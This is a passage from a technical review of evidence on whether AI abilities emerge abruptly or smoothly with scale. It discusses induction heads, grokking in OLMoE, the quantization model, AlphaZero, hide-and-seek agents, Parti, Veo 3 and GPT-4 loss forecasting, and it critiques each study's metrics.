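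Olsson and colleagues also removed induction heads from finished models. In small models made up only of attention layers, this eliminated almost all the benefit the models got from earlier text, which Olsson and colleagues regard as strong causal evidence. Most language models also have layers that process each token separately. For small models of that type, the removals leave little doubt that induction heads contribute to this benefit, but the evidence that they account for most of it is only moderate. Olsson and colleagues did no removal experiments on their full-scale models, so the evidence there is mainly a correlation in time, based on as few as 15 saved copies per model.

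*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes removing all the induction heads from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and testing them on artificial token sequences. The two smaller models fell to chance. The largest did much worse but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference to any of the models. This extends the causal evidence to much larger models, but only for a task that suits induction heads well. It doesn't establish how much induction heads contribute on ordinary text, or that their formation caused the original jump in models of this size.

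Theory can also help predict when an induction head will form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal copying task. They found that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length would make it take about four times as long. The same rule may not hold for a full-sized model trained on ordinary text.

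### Looking for transitions in ordinary pretraining

In the grokking experiments, a network trains on the same few thousand examples over and over. During pretraining, the main stage of training on a large body of text, a language model usually trains on each text about once, so it has less opportunity to memorize everything first and generalize later.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They took ten copies of the model saved at even intervals during pretraining, briefly trained each to follow instructions, and tested them on mathematics, programming and two kinds of factual and common-sense questions. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss had become low and stayed low. By this standard, the model memorized different texts at different times, and its test scores began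 to improve steadily only after it had memorized a good deal of text. Li and colleagues conclude that grokking does not occur across the whole model, where most test answers would improve together long after the model had fitted its training data.

They do report "local" grokking. They grouped training texts by when the model memorized them and test questions by when the model's answers became permanently correct, then matched groups with similar content. In the matched pairs they show, test accuracy jumped some time after the training loss had settled.

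The leap itself is weak evidence because of how the groups were formed. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model permanently masters another 100 of them at each of the ten copies. Overall accuracy then rises by 10 points each time. But accuracy on the 100 questions mastered at the sixth copy must jump to 100 per cent at that copy, because we chose them for being mastered then. The delay between memorizing a text and answering related questions is more informative, though it depends on whether similar content is a good guide to which texts helped with which questions.

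Li and colleagues also examined how OLMoE processes text internally. In each layer, the model sends each token to only a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. As training went on, similar texts took more similar routes through the experts, even after the loss on those texts had settled. Li and colleagues found that this similarity closely tracked the model's test results. This is evidence that a realistic language model keeps changing internally after its loss settles, and it does not depend on any jump in the scores.

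An average loss could also hide jumps that affect only some of the data. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such jumps by tracking the loss on individual examples and splitting each change in loss by the direction in which the parameters moved. They then grouped examples whose curves changed at the same time. In a small model that added three-digit numbers, the ordinary loss curves separated examples only by digit position, but splitting the loss by direction also revealed the skill of carrying. They also report interpretable groups in a model trained on English.

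This is good evidence that a model can learn separate skills at separate times even when the overall curve is smooth, but weaker evidence that it learns each skill abruptly. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve's change accelerates most, and even a very gradual curve has such a point.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, make a stronger claim about a much smaller model. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter transformer to write text one character at a time, using about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, and repeated the run with five seeds. The loss fell smoothly, but around epochs 230 to 250 of 600, the model went from producing mostly fragments to mostly real words, and the average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The change was visible on a linear time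 axis, without the logarithmic scale that makes Power and colleagues' curve look steep.

Hong and Hong argue that their measures are continuous and so escape the objection about scoring rules. However, they count a word as correct only if the whole word occurs in the training text, which is an all-or-nothing score. If a model's character errors were independent, raising its character accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent would raise its accuracy on three-letter words from 12.5 to 73 per cent.

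Their main statistical measure has a similar problem. They divided the output into stretches of 21 words, counted the correct and incorrect words in each, and divided the variance of each count by its mean. The ratio fell from near 1 to well below it for correct words and rose towards 1 for incorrect ones, which they interpret as a reorganization of the model's language. But if a share p of the words is correct and each word is independent of the others, the ratio is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Greater accuracy alone would therefore produce most of the reported reversal, although it doesn't explain a brief irregularity they saw near the transition.

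Induction heads remain the best-supported case of an abrupt change in language models trained on ordinary text. The 2026 Pythia experiments, in which some small runs never learned to continue a repeated sequence, involve the same kind of copying. Neither provides much evidence about whether models acquire more complex abilities, such as programming or mathematics, in the same way.

### Measures found after the jump

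A progress measure would be most useful as a warning, but researchers have found most of them by working backwards. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually work out the mechanism in the finished network, then look for it in earlier copies. Nanda and colleagues could not have calculated the restricted loss at epoch 5,000 of their first run, because they did not yet know which five frequencies the network would end up using. They acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when a transition will happen.

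The methods for language models also rely on hindsight. Li and colleagues' definition of a memorized text depends on its loss at the final checkpoint, so a developer would need a substitute during training. Kangaslahti and colleagues choose their directions using checkpoints from the whole run, and discard those along which the loss did not fall by the end.

The weight measure for parities is an exception, since anyone can calculate it during training without knowing which inputs matter. But a rise in the measure indicates only that the network is learning some pattern. Barak and colleagues could interpret the rise because they had set the task and had a theory of how networks solve it.

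A measure found in one network can still help with the next. Someone training another network to add modulo 113 would know to look for rotations and might detect them thousands of epochs before the test score improved. But the case that matters most for takeoff is an ability that no model has yet had. Researchers would have no finished mechanism to study, so they would have to guess what to measure.

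## How a smooth total loss can be made of separate jumps

A model's total loss can fall smoothly even if its individual abilities improve abruptly. If the model picks up thousands of small skills suddenly but at different times, the separate drops in loss can add up to a curve with no visible steps. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a mathematical model that produces both the power law in the loss and sudden changes in particular abilities.

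### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud and colleagues suppose that predicting text takes a long list of separate skills, such as recalling a fact or carrying out a procedure. They call the skills quanta, after Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete amounts. A network has either learned a skill or not, and it learns the most useful ones first. The frequencies of the skills follow a power law:

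pₖ = c / kᵅ⁺¹

Here pₖ is the share of tokens that depend on the kth most common skill, α is a positive constant, and c makes the shares add up to one.

In the simplest version, each token depends on a single skill, and every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it. The loss that a network could still remove is then proportional to the combined frequency of the skills it lacks. After n skills, that is

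pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + pₙ₊₃ + …

Replacing the sum with an integral from n to infinity gives c / (αnᵅ), so the remaining loss falls roughly as n to the power −α. This excludes the loss that comes from the unpredictability of text, which no skill can remove.

With α = 1, the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.645. The first ten add up to 1.550, so a network with ten skills still has 5.8 per cent of the reducible loss left. The eleventh skill adds 1/121 to the sum, which removes another 0.5 per cent of the original reducible loss.

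| Skills learned | Reducible loss left | Removed by the next skill, as a share of the original loss | Removed by the next skill, as a share of what was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 15% | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.50% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 0.0060% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.00006% | 0.1% |

The network would go from failure to success in one step on a test containing only tokens that need the eleventh skill. That step would be hard to see on the curve of total loss, and later steps would be invisible.

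To relate skills to scale, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. Doubling the parameters then doubles the number of skills a network can hold, and the loss falls as a power of model size with exponent α. They also assume that a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn each skill. With α = 1, the twentieth most common skill appears a quarter as often as the tenth, so learning twenty skills takes four times as much data as learning ten. In general, the loss falls as a power of the amount of data with exponent α/(α + 1). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the two limits and adds that repeating text creates no new rare skills, so a larger model gains less when fresh text runs short.

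The scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models allows a rough check of these exponents. Its exponent is 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Given the parameter exponent, the quantization model would predict 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25, for data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "Domino" model, in which skills are learned one after another and each takes about the same number of training steps. This model makes the exponents for parameters and steps equal, so it would predict 0.34 for steps. Chinchilla's data exponent is closer to the quantization model's prediction, but Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from several studies and found them too messy to support or contradict their model.

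### A task built from separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on a variant of the parity task that Barak and colleagues had studied. Each input contained 100 bits and a label for one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask had its own three bits, and the network had to compute whether the number of ones among them was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with α = 0.4.

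The average loss fell roughly as a power law when the researchers made the networks wider or gave them more data. The loss on a single subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for common subtasks. The measured exponents only partly matched the theory. For training steps, the predicted exponent was 0.29 and the measured one was about 0.45, because rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than the theory assumes.

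The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built both the separate skills and the power law into the data. Later mathematical work has the same limitation. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) proves that a shallow network can learn the components of a target at separate times while its total loss follows a power law, if the sizes of the components also follow a power law. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes a simplified model of the parity task. With one parameter fitted to the time when a small network learned its first skill, the model predicted when the network would learn the later ones.

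A common objection to the quantization model is that real skills build on one another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the model for typically treating skills as independent contributions that add up. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) adds dependencies between skills. In this version, a network next learns whichever available skill has the highest ratio of frequency to difficulty, and the difficulty depends on what the network already knows. For example, computing x⁸ may be much easier to learn once a network can square a number, because squaring x three times gives x⁸.

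Minniti and colleagues also tested this on parity tasks. With 64 independent tasks, the fall in average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the fall on a typical single task. In another experiment, each of 32 tasks combined a parity of its own with one that other tasks also used. The loss on one task fell halfway when the network learned the first part, stayed there, and fell again when it learned the second. A skill with several parts can therefore improve in stages even if the network learns each part abruptly. They have not tested their version on ordinary text or on large language models.

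### Individual tokens in language models

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens of ordinary text. The average loss of the six smallest models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model departed from it. The loss on some individual tokens dropped at a single model size, while on most tokens it fell at several sizes.

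Michaud and colleagues explain the difference with terms from genetics. A "monogenic" token depends on one skill, as some traits depend on one gene, and a "polygenic" token depends on many. If ten skills each help a little with a token and models learn each skill at a different model size, the loss on that token falls in ten small steps that look gradual. A task made of such tokens would also improve gradually, unless models happened to learn its skills at similar sizes.

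This explanation is hard to test because almost any curve can be fitted by assuming the right number of skills. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they allow that a smooth process might explain gradual improvement more simply. They also had only one run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be due to differences between seeds.

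*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* looked for the skills more directly by grouping tokens according to how training on each one would change the network's parameters. Tokens that cause similar changes probably rely on the same part of the network. The method found many coherent groups among 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes followed a power law in rank, with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the 1.08 that the paper's theory predicts from the loss curve. But on the parity task, where the true exponent was 1.4, the same method gave about 1.1. That error is almost twice the gap between 1.24 and 1.08, so the approximate match for language is weak evidence for the theory.

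The method also puts each token in a single group, although most tokens seem to need several skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues split the loss by direction partly to avoid this problem, since a token can then share one skill with some tokens and another skill with others.

A smooth loss could also arise without separate skills. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studies networks that store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. When the overlap is weak, the loss comes from features the network has not learned, and it follows a power law only if the features' frequencies do, much as in the quantization model. When the overlap is strong, the loss is close to a power law whatever the frequencies are, and missing features account for almost none of it. Widening such a network could gradually reduce the interference among all its features, without any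 of them appearing suddenly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the supporting measurements on language models cover only the output layer and don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

Intermediate cases are also possible. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel instead of one by one. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually formed useful internal features before suddenly mastering a task, much as Barak and colleagues had found with parities.

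### Competence on combinations of skills

Understanding a sentence usually takes several skills at once. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) illustrates this with an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader needs to handle pronouns, follow the word "because" and know something about demonstrations.

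Arora and Goyal begin with the puzzle of how a tiny change in loss can accompany a large change in behaviour. Their answer is that most of the loss is unpredictability that no model can remove. In the Chinchilla scaling law,

loss = 1.61 + 406.4 / N⁰·³⁴ + 410.7 / D⁰·²⁸

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 1.61 is the irreducible part. Going from 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens to ten times as many of each lowers the total loss by only 12 per cent, from 2.10 to 1.86. But it halves the excess over 1.61, which is where they expect a model's misunderstandings to show up.

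The theory rests on three main assumptions:

- Each passage of text requires a fixed number of skills, drawn independently and at random from a large set.
- Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a passage, and its average loss on them closely tracks its excess loss on ordinary text.
- The excess loss falls with scale as the scaling laws describe.

A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on questions about passages that require that skill. Competence can therefore take any value between 0 and 1, whereas a quantum is either present or absent.

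The theory makes no assumption about which passages the model gets wrong. Because the skills are mixed at random, a small set of failed passages cannot contain most of the passages for many different skills, so the model must do well on most skills. Arora and Goyal extend this to pairs of skills by joining the passages two by two. A joined passage needs twice as many skills and is up to twice as likely to contain an error. If a larger model has half the excess loss, that offsets the increase in errors, and the theory guarantees the larger model the same competence on pairs of skills as it guarantees the smaller model on single skills.

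The table applies the theory's basic formula to passages that need eight skills each. It gives the minimum success rate that the theory guarantees on at least 80 per cent of the skills or skill combinations.

| Passages with errors | Single skills | Pairs | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 44% | 2% |
| 5% | 84% | 69% | 44% |
| 2.5% | 91% | 84% | 69% |

Each row takes roughly ten times the parameters and data of the row above, and so a hundred times the compute. Pairs of skills lag one row behind single skills, and groups of four lag two rows behind, so Arora and Goyal describe competence on combinations as improving almost as fast as on single skills. In percentage points, groups of four improve faster over this range, but only because they start so low. The figures are also lower bounds. The real success rates could be higher and rise more evenly, so the increase from 2 to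 44 per cent does not predict a jump.

More surprisingly, the theory implies that models must become able to combine skills that never appeared together in their training data. With 10,000 skills there are 10³² possible sequences of eight, far more than a training text of 10¹³ tokens could contain. Arora (2024) reports a test called Skill-Mix, in which a model must write a short text on a random topic using a random set of skills. GPT-4 often succeeded with five skills, even though such a combination was unlikely to have occurred in its training data. This is evidence that models can combine skills, but it doesn't show how quickly the ability grows with scale.

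The assumption of random mixing is doubtful, since a legal contract and a children's story require very different skills. Arora and Goyal allow for separate fields such as mathematics or finance, but their theory can't predict how quickly the loss falls within each one. The theory's guarantees also cover only text that resembles the training data.

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) derives a threshold from a different assumption, that a model can combine two skills only if a chain of randomly formed links joins them. By a standard result about random networks, almost no skills belong to one large connected group until they average more than one link each. The group contains 58 per cent of skills at an average of 1.5 links and 80 per cent at 2. The chance that five given skills all belong to it is almost zero below one link, 7 per cent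 at 1.5 and 32 per cent at 2. The rise is smoother for tasks that mix skills of different levels, because each level has its threshold at a different scale.

### A skill's share of the loss and its importance

Under the quantization model, a large sudden drop in total loss is unlikely once a network has learned the common skills. After n skills, the next one removes only about α/n of the remaining loss. With Pythia's exponent of α = 0.083 and a thousand skills learned, that is less than one part in 10,000. The network would have to learn many skills at once to produce a visible step. The bump in the loss curve from induction heads fits this pattern, since it occurs early in training and comes from a skill that helps with a lot of text.

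But a skill's weight in the loss depends on how often it is needed to predict text, and it can matter far more outside text. If the same exponent held for the whole list of skills, the 100,000th would come up about once in 3.3 million tokens. A training text of 300 billion tokens would contain about 90,000 uses of it, possibly enough to learn from, but learning it would remove only 0.00003 per cent of the reducible loss. The loss curve would look the same whether the skill was the grammar of a little-used file format or the last step in finding a security flaw in software that runs on millions of computers.

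How abruptly such an ability appears depends on how many skills it needs and which ones the model still lacks. If a task needs fifty skills and a model has forty-nine, gaining the last one can make the task possible all at once, even though models gained the other forty-nine over several generations. A forecaster who measured only success on the whole task would see a jump and miss the steady progress that separate tests of each skill would show.

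Dependencies between skills could make a jump broader. If many tasks lacked only the same skill, a model that learned it would become able to do all of them at once. This is less likely under the ratio proposed by Minniti and colleagues, because a skill that many tasks need comes up often in training and so tends to be learned early. It would arrive late only if it were also very hard to learn. Their experiments on parities and number names can't show whether today's largest models still lack any such skill.

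## Abrupt abilities in game agents, multi-agent learning and image generators

Sudden changes also occur outside language models. Small networks grok arithmetic, and Schaeffer and colleagues made the performance of image networks appear to jump by changing the metric. Game-playing programs and image and video generators provide more realistic cases. Researchers varied training time in some of these cases and model size in others, and in one the agents faced opponents that kept changing.

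### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learns board games by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses both to look ahead, which produces stronger moves than the network does alone. The network then trains to predict the moves selected by the search and the results of the games. Training starts from random play and uses no human games.

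In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues followed the network through a million training steps. They fitted linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a human chess concept, such as king safety, from the numbers inside the network. For many concepts, the probes' accuracy began to rise around step 32,000. The probe for the overall evaluation of a position, as calculated by the conventional chess program Stockfish, improved substantially only after step 16,000 and levelled off at about step 128,000.

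The network's choice of moves also changed quickly. It learned roughly what each piece is worth between steps 10,000 and 30,000, and standard openings between steps 25,000 and 60,000. The opening move 1. e4 went from one of twenty options to an established choice in about 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of training. Black's four usual replies to it started with a combined probability of 20 per cent, as four of the twenty legal moves, and rose to 80 per cent between steps 25,000 and 60,000.

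An all-or-nothing score can't have caused these changes, since the researchers tracked probabilities. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network had to learn enough about the value of pieces before a good opening could bring a tangible advantage. If so, opening knowledge depends on an earlier skill, much as Minniti and colleagues propose for other networks.

The timing was consistent between runs, but what the program learned sometimes varied. In one well-known position, two of four runs eventually gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, while the other two strongly favoured a different reply. McGrath and colleagues warn that the timing also depends on training settings, such as how often the program updates the copy of the network that generates new games.

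The move probabilities are better evidence than the probes. A probe can respond to something that accompanies a concept rather than the concept itself, and it can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. But McGrath and colleagues chose which openings to present, so they measured how quickly those particular examples changed, not how often chess knowledge appears quickly. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, judged sample games between saved copies of the network before he saw the other results. He found that it had a crude grasp of material at step 16,000 and a solid one at 32,000, while its handling of king safety was still improving between 64,000 and 128,000.

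### Playing strength in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) looked for sudden improvements in a different game and found none. Such "spikes" in performance might mean that an agent had discovered a key insight. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero agents to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. He used boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and varied compute by changing the network size and the length of training.

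Jones saved 2,800 copies of the agents, had them play one another, and converted the results into Elo ratings. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and the difference d between two players' ratings gives the first player's chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Between random and perfect play, the best agent's rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute. The table applies the formula to an agent and an opponent whose ratings both follow this trend.

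| Agent's compute relative to its opponent's | Rating difference | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | −1,000 | 0.3% |
| One tenth | −500 | 5% |
| Half | −150 | 30% |
| Equal | 0 | 50% |
| Double | +150 | 70% |
| Ten times | +500 | 95% |

Testing the agents against only one strong opponent would show almost no wins at first and then a steep rise. The rating straightens this curve, just as log-probability can straighten a curve of exact-match scores. It also assumes that skill can be ranked in a single order, which fails in games like rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy beats one rival and loses to another.

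Although the curve is smooth, no agent beat random play below a certain amount of compute, and that threshold quadrupled each time the board grew by one row and column. The compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each such increase. Jones also cautions that the lack of spikes may be specific to Hex, which has very simple rules.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports similarly regular curves for AlphaZero agents in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, as compute or network size increases. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes these curves as power laws in playing strength, because an Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength. A player with twice its opponent's strength wins two games for every one it loses. In Hex, a gain of 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute means that strength grows roughly as compute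 to the power 1.25.

### How a smooth rating can hide sudden concepts

A rating combines everything that affects the result of a game, so one new concept may barely change it. Suppose two agents are evenly matched until one of them learns a tactic that comes up in a tenth of their games and always wins when it does. That agent wins 55 per cent of all games, a lead of only 35 rating points. A 17 per cent increase in compute would produce the same gain on Jones's curve. If an agent learned twenty such tactics at different times, each could appear suddenly while the rating seemed to climb steadily.

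Jones's method smooths the curve further because he took the best agent at each level of compute from many networks of different sizes. A single training run followed an S-shaped curve, from random play up to a plateau. A sudden improvement in one run would have barely changed the overall curve if another agent with the same compute already played as well.

AlphaZero's chess rating rose faster while the concepts were forming. McGrath and colleagues estimate that it gained about 350 points between training steps 32,000 and 64,000, and about 140 between 64,000 and 128,000. The games used for these estimates began from set opening positions, so a better choice of first moves can't explain the difference. Three saved copies are too few to tell whether the rating jumped during the first interval or its growth was slowing down.

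### Strategies and counter-strategies in hide-and-seek

AlphaZero plays against a copy of itself, so its training games change as it improves. At OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) studied the effect of changing opponents in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, using two teams that played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. Hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. The world contained walls, movable boxes and ramps, and the hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move. Neither team received a reward for touching an object.

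The agents went through six strategies.

| Strategy | When it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | At the start |
| Hiders build forts out of boxes and lock them in place | After about 25 million episodes |
| Seekers climb into the forts with ramps | About 75 million episodes later |
| Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | About 10 million episodes later |
| Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the fort | After 380 million episodes in total |
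| Hiders lock all the boxes before they build | After the seekers learned to ride boxes |

Each strategy changed what the other side needed to learn. A ramp was almost useless to a seeker while the hiders ran around in the open, but it became very valuable once they had forts, because the seeker could use it to get in. A language model trained on a fixed body of text lacks this cause of abruptness. The text doesn't change in response to what the model learns, so a skill that is useful for one token in a million stays that useful throughout training.

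Agents can be slow to adapt when the task changes. Seekers needed about 75 million episodes to learn to get past the forts, while hiders needed only 10 million to learn to counter the ramps. Baker and colleagues note that tool use is hard to discover because only a very specific set of actions increases the reward. The reward is all-or-nothing in this respect, since a seeker that drags a ramp halfway to a fort gains nothing. The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, but the seekers then discovered that they could move a box while standing on it, which the simulation had allowed from the start.

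Reward was a poor measure of progress here because one side's improvement reduces the other's score, so two teams that improve at the same pace can look as if they have stopped learning. Baker and colleagues therefore measured how far the agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked, and plotted three runs with different seeds. These metrics measure behaviour, but the researchers decided where one strategy ended and the next began.

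The sequence also depended on the experimental setup. With random walls, agents reached all six stages, but without walls they reached four, or only two when each team had a single member. In a separate comparison, agents took 132 million episodes to reach ramp defence with the default number of examples per network update, while runs with a quarter as many never reached it.

A sudden strategic advance can be decisive against an opponent but help little on other tasks. Baker and colleagues took agents from each stage and trained them further on five new tasks. Agents from later stages did better on tests of navigation and memory, but on tasks such as building a shelter, they did about as well as agents from before the first use of tools.

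### Legible text in Parti

Google's image generator Parti is closer to the early evidence on language models, because its developers compared four sizes of the model trained on the same data. Parti represents a picture as 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary and predicts them one at a time, much as a language model predicts words. In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) measured image quality with FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones and is lower for better images.

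| Parameters | FID |
|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.10 |
| 750 million | 10.71 |
| 3 billion | 8.10 |
| 20 billion | 7.23 |

The last increase in model size, nearly sevenfold, improved FID the least. But in the examples, only the largest model wrote text precisely. When prompted for a sign that says "Very Deep Learning" or a kangaroo with a sign saying "Welcome Friends!", it spelled the words correctly, while the 3-billion-parameter model did not. FID could easily fail to reflect such a change, because Yu and colleagues calculated it on captions of everyday photographs, few of which call for text in the image.

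Spelling is also scored as all or nothing, which may hide steady progress on single letters. A model that drew each of the 16 letters in "Very Deep Learning" correctly with an independent probability of 0.8 would get the whole phrase right 3 per cent of the time. At a probability of 0.97, it would get it right 61 per cent of the time. Spelling could also have improved either gradually or sharply between the sizes of the two largest models.

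The claim about spelling rests mainly on chosen examples. Yu and colleagues picked the prompts, and for each one the model made 16 images and another model selected the best match. They used the same procedure for every model size and didn't pick the displayed images by hand, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Human judgments are better evidence that the gain was real. Judges thought the largest model matched the prompt better than the 3-billion-parameter one in 62.7 per cent of comparisons, and its advantage was especially clear on prompts that involved writing and symbols.

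### Combining concepts in a diffusion model

An image generator asked for a particular shape and colour succeeds only if it gets both right. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this dependence in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, using a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. Each picture contained one large or small circle or triangle, in red or blue. The researchers trained the model on four of the eight combinations and asked it to generate the other four. They varied the length of training and, in separate experiments, the number of examples of a combination.

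By the fourth epoch, the model produced roughly the right shapes and sizes. It took until about epoch 20 to make blue objects in combinations that differed from the closest training examples in one respect. Small blue triangles, which differed in two respects, appeared suddenly around epoch 40.

Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying three probabilities, one each for the right shape, colour and size. Suppose shape and size are both at 0.95 and colour rises from 0.10 to 0.90. The product jumps from 0.09 to 0.81, while the average of the three probabilities rises only from 0.67 to 0.93. Okawa and colleagues call the smooth progress of an additive score deceptive, because a large red triangle does not partly fulfil a request for a small blue one. Schaeffer and colleagues use similar arithmetic to argue that multiplication creates the appearance of a jump. The product is the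 better measure of whether the user will get the requested picture, though the average better tracks how the components are developing.

Multiplication explains only part of this jump. Much of the delay came from the model's control of colour, which improved late, when its control of shape and size was already good.

Okawa and colleagues also offer a simple formula for how combined abilities develop. If a model has a chance p of learning each of n independent abilities at every step, and never forgets one, the chance that it has all of them after t steps is

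P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

They describe the rise as much sharper when n is larger. With p at 0.01, the formula gives these times:

| Abilities needed | Steps until P is 10% | Steps until P is 90% | Steps between | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 229 | 219 | 22 |
| 5 | 99 | 385 | 286 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 221 | 522 | 301 | 2.4 |

When a task needs more abilities, the initial period of failure is longer, and the rise that follows takes slightly more steps. The rise is sharper only as a ratio, which is how it would appear on a logarithmic axis. The formula therefore better explains why combined abilities arrive late than why they arrive fast.

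The experiment with shapes was tightly controlled, but it used a very simple world. On photographs of faces that varied in gender, smile and hair colour, the order in which combinations appeared only partly matched the theory. Okawa and colleagues propose that the same multiplication partly explains jumps in ability as model size and compute increase. They did not vary either one, and they warn against applying their results directly to large models.

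### Untrained abilities in video models

Video generators have recently shown abilities that nobody specifically trained them for. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Veo 3 by giving it a starting image and a written instruction, then checking whether the resulting eight-second video solved a task. Its broad survey covered 62 tasks, including finding edges in an image, simulating objects that float or sink, and fitting shapes into holes. The researchers generated 12 videos per task and judged the results themselves, so the survey provides chosen examples and rough success rates.

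The researchers measured seven tasks more carefully, comparing Veo 3 with the earlier Veo 2 on most of them. One task was to animate a red circle moving through a maze without crossing a wall, and a program checked the path. Veo 3 solved 78 per cent of 5 × 5 mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Veo 2. When asked to line up all the animals in a picture, Veo 2 showed the right number of animals about as often as expected by chance, while Veo 3 reached 93 per cent within ten attempts.

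A model looks more capable when it gets ten attempts than when it gets one. If the attempts were independent and all the mazes equally hard, a success rate of 78 per cent within ten attempts would correspond to only 14 per cent on a single attempt, and Veo 2's result to 1.5 per cent. Prompt wording also mattered a great deal, so an ability can seem absent because the tester worded the prompt badly. On a task of completing symmetrical patterns, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random patterns.

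Wiedemer and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the video model receives it. They think this rewriter probably solved some tasks, such as a Sudoku. For the mazes, they checked that Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably find the path from the image alone, which makes it more likely that the video model solved them.

Google announced the two versions about five months apart, so the improvement came quickly in calendar time. But comparing them can't show how sharply the ability rises with scale, because they may differ in data and design as well as size. Veo 3's abilities were also uneven. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that it did well at keeping objects and movements consistent over short stretches, but was weak at long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and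 abstract logic. The paper concluded that Veo 3 was not yet reliable as a reasoner on its own.

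## Whether an ability can be predicted before it appears

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* reports that many readers took the early reports of emergence as evidence against forecasting. Whether they were right depends on what the forecaster has to predict. The next model's loss is the easiest target, and its score on a chosen test is harder. If no existing model beats chance on that test, the forecaster must also predict the scale at which the score will start to rise. Foreseeing an ability that nobody has thought to test is the hardest task. Success at one of these four tasks is weak evidence about the others.

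### Forecasting the loss

OpenAI gave the best-known demonstration with GPT-4. As OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains, the company wanted reliable forecasts because it could not afford to tune such a large run by trial and error. It trained smaller models with the same methods, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without any partial results from it, OpenAI used this curve to predict the final loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. The prediction proved highly accurate.

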